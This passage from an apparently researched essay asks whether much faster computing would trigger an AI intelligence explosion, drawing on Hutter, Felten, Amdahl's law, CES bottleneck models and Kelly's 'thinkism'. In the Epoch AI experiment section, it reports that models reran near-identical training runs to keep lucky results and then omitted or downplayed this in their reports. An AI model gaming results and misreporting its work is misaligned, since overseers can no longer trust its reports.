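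The AI company Prime Intellect found something similar in about 100 runs of another contest to improve a training program. Claude Fable and Opus 5 led whether it compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal numbers of output tokens. The organisers had slightly overstated how much results varied by chance, and the runs in which models measured this variation themselves clustered near the top of the table, so careful method evidently mattered as well as the size of the budget.

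### What people would notice

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by asking what happens when different parts of a system run faster. His thought experiment has "insiders", software minds in a simulated world, and "outsiders", ordinary people watching from the real one.

| What runs faster | What insiders notice | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minds and their surroundings | Nothing, unless they can see the real world, which slows down | Everything inside speeds up |
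| Surroundings only | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it | Better-informed decisions |
| Minds only | More time to think about each observation, but a longer wait for the next | Better-reasoned decisions |

If a simulated scientist and a simulated laboratory both run twice as fast, the scientist makes the same discoveries by the same simulated date. If everything inside the simulation kept speeding up as in Yudkowsky's series, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a few years of real time, and the real world would seem to them to come to a stop. Hutter notes that people in the real world would look slower to the insiders but no less intelligent.

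Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect on a mind as slowing the mind down. Hutter gives the example of someone with very slow colleagues. If the colleagues speed up, that person gets more done and knows more before each decision. But a mind of fixed speed can only use so much information, even with instant access to all of it.

Speeding up only the mind lets it reflect more. Hutter considers reflection a key part of intelligence and expects more of it to improve the mind's decisions. This gain may have a limit too, because the mind has no more facts than before. Faster AI chips mostly speed up only the mind, since they do not speed up factories, laboratories or customers. Programming is a partial exception because the tests that an AI programmer runs are also software, so a faster computer may speed up the AI's surroundings as well.

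Extra computing could also run more minds at the same speed. No individual would become more intelligent, although the group might. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good the decision is.

Outsiders might not recognise an intelligence explosion as it happened. They could record the insiders and replay the recording slowly, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually they could measure only rough statistics. The insiders could send summaries, but no faster than a human brain can absorb them. The insiders' own messages might look like random noise, because making a message as short as possible removes every predictable pattern from it.

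Hutter's analysis complicates the objection from instant computing, because people might stop noticing improvement either when the machines have stopped improving or when the machines have become too fast and strange to follow.

Hutter probably overstates how hidden an explosion would be. The argument works best for a virtual society that keeps to itself on a fixed amount of matter. If the machines kept turning more matter into computers, they would compete with people for it, and Hutter agrees that people would notice. People can also judge a mind by its results. Someone who cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still see who won the game, and outsiders could see new medicines, proofs or chips without understanding how the insiders made them.

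### How speed turns into better answers

If a user will wait a fixed time for an answer, a new machine that generates 17,000 tokens a second can produce 340 times as many tokens in that time as an old one that generates 50 a second. The new machine can use the extra tokens to search further, reason at greater length or compare more attempts.

A faster machine lets a chess program look further ahead. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility must consider about 35 times as many positions for each further move by either player. A 340-fold speed-up therefore lets it look fewer than two moves further. Real programs skip unpromising lines, so they gain more depth than this, but each extra move still multiplies the work.

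A language model can write more reasoning before it answers, which is how GPT-6 Astra gets better test scores at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. According to Hutter, some search and planning methods reach the best possible answer in simple settings with unlimited computing, but most methods level off below it in realistic learning problems.

Comparing many attempts works well if a program can recognise a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

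1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 340 attempts give a 97 per cent chance that at least one is correct. But if the machine cannot recognise the correct answer, it has to pick at random and still succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance, 340 attempts succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, even with a perfect check. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts do not help.

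OpenAI sells a version of this approach. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line. An "ultra" mode that divides the work among subagents scored 91.9, reducing the shortfall from a perfect score by more than a quarter, from 11.2 points to 8.1.

How a model uses its computing can matter more than how much it has. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test on ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, in which the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. Faster hardware would have sped up the model's repeated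 work, but better memory made much of that work unnecessary.

The ability to benefit from extra time is part of intelligence. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. Every AI agent did better than the humans when both had two hours. But the humans improved more with extra time, so the two-hour results were a poor guide to who would do better in a week.

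### Exponential computing for linear gains

Computer chess has the longest record of how extra computing affects performance. The standard measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the points.

The computer scientist Edward Felten examined this record in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University. The ratings of the best programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power had grown exponentially and the programs' methods had improved at a similar pace, so each doubling of these inputs had added roughly the same number of rating points.

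Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the same pattern elsewhere. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, people applied exponentially more computing over time but got only linear improvements in performance.

Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million-fold, and Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags behind hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

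Thorstad invites supporters of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, because it is growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that computing spending at one leading company, Anthropic, grows fourfold a year, so the horizon has grown faster than that spending.

Better hardware accounts for only part of that trend, because developers have also improved their models' training and methods. The horizon is an uneven scale, since Fithian found that some tenfold increases in it are much harder for AI than others. Even so, the horizon's growth makes it unsafe to assume that performance always improves linearly.

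### Felten's almost linear growth

Felten used the chess record to question Good's claim that machines that design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, so that exponential increases in the designer's intelligence bring only linear increases in how well it designs. Let *I* be the intelligence of the current machine. Felten's assumption is that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of *I*:

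*dI/dt* = *k* ln *I*

where *k* is a constant. After a long time *T*, intelligence is then roughly proportional to *T* ln *T*, which is only a little faster than growth in a straight line.

A comparison with other rules shows how much the result depends on the logarithm. In each row below, intelligence starts at 2, *k* is 1, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Rate of improvement | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
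|---|---|---|
| ln *I* | 177 | About 78,600 |
| *I* | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| *I*² | 0.499 | 0.499999 |

The middle rule gives exponential growth. The last gives singular growth of the kind in Solomonoff's equations, and this growth becomes infinite at time 0.5. Under Felten's rule, machines keep improving each other forever without an intelligence explosion.

Felten found it very plausible, as would someone with a background in computational complexity (the study of how the computing a problem needs grows with its size), that designing machines resembles chess. Felten did not claim to know that the two are alike, but thought people who predict an explosion should have to explain why machine design would be different.

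### How the scale changes the shape

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. The Elo rating shows why this matters, because it is a logarithm. If one player is *D* points ahead of another, the expected score corresponds to odds of

10^(*D*/400) to 1

A lead of 400 rating points gives odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Felten's chess graph would therefore show exponential improvement if its vertical axis measured odds instead of points.

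The same change of scale transforms Felten's growth rule. Let *I* be a score of the Elo type, and let *K* = *e*ᴵ be the corresponding odds, with suitable units. Then

*dK/dt* = *K* × *dI/dt* = *kK* ln(ln *K*)

The percentage growth rate of *K* is *k* ln(ln *K*), which keeps rising, though extremely slowly, so *K* grows super-exponentially. It does not reach a singularity, because *I*, and therefore *K*, is finite on every date. The same history of machine improvement can thus look barely faster than linear when measured by *I* and faster than exponential when measured by *K*.

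Hutter gives a more extreme example, in which perfect chess has a score of 1 and the best program at each time *t* before 1 has a score of *t*. The score rises steadily to 1. If researchers instead report 1/(1 − score), the number goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, although the chess is the same.

A choice of units cannot by itself create or prevent an intelligence explosion. A useful measure of intelligence tracks something outside the scale, such as how long a machine takes to design its successor or how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. Felten doesn't connect the logarithm to any such quantity, but he does show that self-improvement doesn't have to lead to an explosion. That was enough to answer Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

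Recent work at AI companies is more direct evidence than chess. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). More computing power did not explain the change, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that percentage. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

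In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the writer Ramez Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast but calculates that the feedback from better AI to still better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. METR's result makes Felten's logarithmic rule look too pessimistic for the present, because if intelligence hardly affected the rate of improvement, we would not expect a doubling within a year. The result does not establish that the acceleration will last.

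### Why hard problems may not prevent an explosion

Naam had earlier made a complexity argument similar to Felten's. If designing a mind becomes harder with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam expected self-improvement to die out.

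Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this cannot be literally right, because the AI could match itself by making a copy. A more reasonable reading is that each further gain takes more computing than the last. In that case progress slows only if the supply of computing is fixed, and an AI useful enough to earn money could buy more. Faster and cheaper hardware would help an intelligence explosion most in this situation, since it could allow improvements that had come to need too much computing for older machines.

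Gwern also argues that complexity theory leaves out much that matters in practice. Its results often concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while people usually need good approximate solutions to ordinary ones. A delivery company, for example, needs only a reasonably short route through the towns it serves. Programmers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The theory also leaves out constant factors, so its results can be the same for two machines even if one is a thousand times faster.

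A small advantage in each decision can also compound into a large one over a long project or a career. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2,882, with the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016. Komodo's expected score in a single game is about 94 per cent. If draws are ignored, its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8 per cent.

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern thinks that each added neuron brings a smaller gain and that humans are not much smarter than cats on an absolute scale, yet only humans have transformed the planet. But this comparison concerns the size and organisation of brains, not their speed. Running a cat's brain 113 times faster would be like Vinge's example of running a dog's mind at high speed.

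Gwern's reply is convincing against the claim that hard problems make powerful AI impossible, but it does not show that growth would be explosive. Buying ever more computing for each gain works only while the supply grows quickly enough, and an advantage that wins a chess match does not necessarily make the next chess program easier to write.

### Where extra speed stops helping

Extra speed cannot make a machine better at a game it already plays perfectly. In noughts and crosses, an optimal player never loses, and more computing cannot improve on that. Hutter imagines a world containing only this game, where a speed explosion could happen but an intelligence explosion could not. Chess also has an optimal strategy in principle, but finding it requires searching every possible game to the end, so real programs can get closer to it without reaching it.

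Intelligence might have an upper limit even in the world as a whole. Hutter formally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, has the highest score. Real machines could approach that score but never pass it.

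An upper limit on the intelligence score would prevent an intelligence explosion only if humans were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are but cannot rule it out. A tiny difference in the score might also decide who survives or holds power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The limit therefore doesn't determine how much further machines could go in practice.

Missing information is a more common obstacle. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to find out whether it is fair. The share of heads in ten tosses typically differs from the true probability by about 16 percentage points. A faster computer can analyse those ten results in less time, but reducing the error to 1.6 points takes about a thousand tosses. Some missing facts are available only from physical experiments, whose pace does not depend on the computer's speed.

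Speed also helps much less when a program cannot check the quality of the work. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes a success on a task that a program could check. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, wrote a small GPU program that ran over 15 per cent better than the best human versions. The computer could time every attempt, so the method could try many and keep the fastest. Engineers who had set the task thought the method's strategy resembled that of the best humans but was better executed.

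The same article contrasts such gains with deeper human contributions. One is Muon, a training method from October 2024 that came from original research. It cut the time for a well-known training contest by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Researchers can confirm that Muon is faster by timing it, but they can't use timing to decide which unfamiliar idea deserves weeks of work.

### Large budgets for open-ended research

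Epoch AI tested whether leading models could find an idea of that kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, to invent a better way to train language models. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the tests and decide what to try next.

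Epoch compared the two models' results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a training method described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In standard training, a model often learns only whether an attempt succeeded. The new method also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, to show the model in much more detail what went wrong.

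Neither model found anything comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure was 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models spent part of their budgets repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. If results are normally distributed, the best of 10 equivalent runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A faster machine could therefore make a useless method look better and better by allowing more reruns. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own out of its report.

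Carrying out an idea was evidently difficult too. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still scored below it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reconstruction of the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several bad results.

The experiment covered only one invention, and the main comparison used models that their makers have since replaced. Epoch also tested only one amount of computing, so it cannot rule out success with ten or a hundred times as much, though the way the models used their 3,000 hours gives little reason to expect it.

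In another 2026 study, AI agents did not use all the computing available to them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two agents, each given six days and $3,000 to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's human authors judged the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Neither agent had spent half its money, and one stopped seven hours early. They could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but had trouble deciding which hypothesis to pursue and when to abandon a failing approach. Their own automatic reviews identified many of the faults the human judges later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them.

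People still make many of these decisions at AI companies. The *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in late November 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that runs its models for users. That code is fairly easy to check, so being able to check work does not guarantee that agents will succeed at it.

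Progress in making computers faster is easier to measure than progress in most research. Engineers can time a program, and software can test whether a smaller circuit still gives the right outputs, as it must have done when OpenAI's AI tools helped to shrink parts of the Jalapeño chip. A faster machine can try more designs and keep the best. So if speed improves ability at some kinds of work sooner than at others, making computers even faster may be among the earlier ones, though this benefit may not extend to building the chips.

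## What stays slow when computing takes no time?

Infinitely fast computers would not finish a project instantly if some of the work happens outside them. Most work on AI software is computing, so it could speed up enormously. But building factories, gathering new facts about the world and waiting for people to make decisions would still take a long time.

### Amdahl's law

The page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent choosing food. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. With an infinitely fast car, the trip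 would be three times as fast.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines that divide work among many processors. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* falls to zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). A project that is 90 per cent computing can therefore go at most 10 times faster, and one that is 99 per cent computing at most 100 times faster. The table includes a 340-fold speedup, which is the speed of the Taalas chip relative to a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

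| Share of project that is computing | Computing 10 times faster | Computing 340 times faster | Instant computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times sooner | 2.0 times sooner | 2 times sooner |
| 90% | 5.3 times sooner | 9.7 times sooner | 10 times sooner |
| 99% | 9.2 times sooner | 77 times sooner | 100 times sooner |

If computing takes up 90 per cent of a project's time, hardware that is 340 times faster brings the project within 3 per cent of its maximum speed, and even faster hardware would hardly help. This is a better reason than the limits of human perception to expect the benefits of faster computing to level off, but where they level off depends heavily on how much of the work is computing.

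Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science. If AI made 40 per cent of scientific work 90 times faster, science as a whole would speed up by only about 65 per cent. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, partly because the bottlenecks might change, as they would if the shopper had the food delivered.

### Which parts of AI development are computing

An AI company improves its software by writing code, running experiments and training models. Training is computing, and so are nearly all the experiments, because researchers test an idea by training or running a model. Writing code also becomes computing once AI agents do it.

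Experiments use more computing power than the training of finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for runs that did not directly produce one. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small share at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

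| Work | Example of the time it takes | What instant computing would save |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Minutes to days for an AI agent | All of it |
| Running a batch of experiments | Often overnight | All of it |
| Training a leading model | Three months or more | All of it |
| Developing a new chip | More than three years for OpenAI's Jalapeño | Part of the design time |
| Building a chip factory | More than three years for TSMC's first in Arizona, begun in 2021 | Part of the planning |
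| Building a data centre | Four months for xAI's first in Memphis, in an existing factory building | Part of the planning |
| Getting a new American power plant connected and running | Nearly five years for a typical plant completed in 2023 | Very little |
| Collecting data from the world | 13 years for the Human Genome Project | The analysis |
| Making a human decision | 21 minutes just to read a 5,000-word report | None |

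The training figure comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Even if all 16 months of design work on Jalapeño had been computing, instant computing would have made the roughly 42-month project only 1.6 times faster.

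Slow factories matter only while computing still takes time. If it took none, a single computer with enough memory could run all the world's AI experiments one after another, and nobody would need a faster chip. Computing can seem instantaneous to a chatbot's users and still be far too slow for this. Hardware would have to become nearly 80 million times faster to fit a three-month training run into a tenth of a second.

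Speeding up some of the work also makes the rest more important. OpenAI reports that writing code and running experiments are getting faster, and expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. It adds that a shortage of computing power may hold back progress more as other obstacles shrink.

### Why computing power might run short

In a software-driven explosion, AI would keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics reply that AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Once the researchers are making the best possible use of their chips, more or cleverer researchers add little. Good ideas also become harder to find, so each takes more experiments than the last and progress slows.

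Tom Davidson of Forethought, who doubts this argument, states it with a formula that economists use to relate a country's output to its labour and machinery. The formula is called the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let *Y* be the pace of software progress, *K* the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of thinking that people and AI put into research, all starting at 1. If both inputs are equally important, then

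*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, research needs both, and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit. For a negative ρ, *L*^ρ falls to zero, and the pace of progress approaches

*Y* = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

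With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times the present pace. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. An elasticity below 1 means there is a ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Maximum pace of progress with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No maximum |

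Davidson examines a sceptical argument whose value of ρ comes from American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity at about 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company buys much more of an input when its relative price falls, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

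Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily thinking can replace computing depended on how they counted experiments. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can largely replace computing and that limited computing puts no ceiling on progress. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those become more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted only these near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was −0.10. Their formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

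Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Most economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by many powers of ten. The estimates also tend to measure short-term effects. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, the workers get in one another's way, but managers can eventually reorganise production to make good use of them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

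The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The sample is small, but it suggests that better thinking could speed up progress a lot with the same chips.

Davidson's most direct reply is that research needs experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If better software makes models twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software does not allow more of those because companies use the savings to train better models. Davidson points out that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster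 than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but progress in AI software did not slow.

Small experiments can still mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents such cases as a possible reason software could not advance quickly without more computing, but calls the evidence shaky.

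A commenter on Davidson's essay found a deeper problem with the formula, which treats thinking and computing alike. If an AI company had its present staff but only an abacus for its experiments, the formula with ρ = −0.4 would predict that no amount of added computing power could make progress more than about six times faster, which is absurd. The ceiling is meaningful only if thinking and computing are in balance today. The commenter doubted that they were, because the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold.

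Davidson still takes the shortage seriously. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, the shortage would hardly matter early in an explosion, but would matter a great deal once the amount of thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone will make chips 100,000 times more effective for training within a year. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are shakier than most people realise.

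### If computing were free

Instant computing would remove the shortage of computing power on which the sceptics rely. AI experiments are computation, so computers that took no time could run as many as anyone wanted. The sceptics' argument is a reason to doubt that software could cause an explosion on today's chips, but also to expect a great deal from better chips, because the worse the shortage is now, the more ending it would help.

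In the CES formula, instantaneous computing means that *K* grows without limit. If people still do all the thinking, *L* stays at 1, and with ρ = −0.2 progress can again be at most 32 times as fast. But if AI can do all the thinking, instantaneous computing also provides unlimited AI researchers. *L* then grows without limit too, and so does the pace of progress, whatever the value of ρ. Davidson's forecast would change less than the sceptics', because he already thinks an explosion might happen on a fixed stock of chips. Instantaneous computing would mainly remove the ceiling he expects in the later stages.

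Hardware that is fast but not instant might help much less. If chips become 1,000 times faster and companies make their largest training runs 1,000 times bigger, a near-frontier experiment takes as long as it did before. Researchers can run more of these experiments only if their company uses some of the extra speed for research instead of bigger models.

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that might limit AI's self-improvement: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. If computing took no time, only human labour and data could still limit it. They estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more of these inputs. That acceleration would require a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more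 productive, and the recent figure is about 9 per cent.

The importance of human labour depends on how many research tasks only people can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the most research that a fixed group of people could achieve with unlimited AI help. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the maximum is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times when it can do 90 per cent, and 130,000 times when it can do 99 per cent. These figures are much higher than Amdahl's because the people can all move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. If tasks could not replace one another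 at all, σ would be zero and the formula would become Amdahl's 1/(1 − α).

In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and better software to keep increasing the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply. Tadepalli scores each condition, and a score above 1 is enough to meet it. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and only 1.07 for supplying labour. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of simulations.

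If computing took no time, AI labour would be unlimited whatever the software, so the chance of an explosion would depend only on AI taking over human tasks. An explosion would then be more likely than in Tadepalli's simulations, but far from certain, because the score of 3.45 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is a serious omission for today's chips but would not matter if computing were instantaneous.

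If models could do researchers' work, AI labour might already be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI would use roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that research cannot be divided among more and more workers indefinitely. Faster computing avoids some of this problem because it also speeds up steps that must be done in sequence.

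### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that faster thinking cannot speed up physical processes. *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, however cleverly, because the papers do not contain enough data. New data would have to come from experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years because cells work at their own pace. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

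A computer can simulate a cell much faster than a real cell lives, but Kelly points out that someone must then check the simulation against real cells. He accepts that AI would speed up science but denies that it would bring instant discoveries, and he expects the physical world to limit how quickly many inventions can be made.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers this objection. It concedes that a civilisation of very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, and that the wait could become its main bottleneck, but argues that better thinkers would need to wait less often. They might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. They could run many rough tests at once instead of a series of careful ones, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards.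 If they had ten plausible theories, they might skip the test and build a device that would work under any of them.

One of its examples is the Human Genome Project. Scientists expected to need 15 years and $3 billion to read the human genetic code. With better methods and equipment, they mapped most of the genome in the last two years and finished $300 million under budget, but the project still took 13 years.

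Amdahl's law shows how much such improvements could matter. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of computing and one year of physical experiments. With instant computing, it would take one year. If better planning could also get the same information from a quarter of the experiments, it would take three months, which is 40 times faster than the original project instead of 10. Kelly is right that there is a limit, but he treats the number of necessary experiments as more fixed than it probably is.

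The supplement also uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example. It says the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. However, Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915, and the prediction he made in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, gave only half the correct bending of starlight. He found the mistake by further thought, which supports the reply, but his reasoning had led to the wrong number for four years.

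Protein folding is a newer test. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years. It replaced many later experiments only because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

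Kelly's objection applies well to new medicines and to new ways of making chips, which engineers must try out in a factory. It applies much less to AI software, since a computer can run both the program and the test. The main exception is data that must be collected in the real world. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect, but doubts that this would stop an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and programming, models already generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, models might have to wait for slower and less reliable laboratory results.

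### Weak links in the economy

Economists have studied what happens when one part of an economy becomes far more productive than the rest. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing. Jones calls slow tasks like this "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

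Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take this to the limit by supposing that some part of the economy becomes infinitely productive. If that part accounts for a share *s* of all spending and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks across the economy. At σ = 0.5 this is the same as Amdahl's limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the slow tasks even more of an obstacle.

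| What becomes infinitely productive | Gain in output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all human labour, 33% of the economy | 19% | 50% | 238% |

On their preferred assumption, infinitely productive software would therefore add less than 1 per cent to output. Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of all tasks, output would be only 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5 per cent, which might include running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient.

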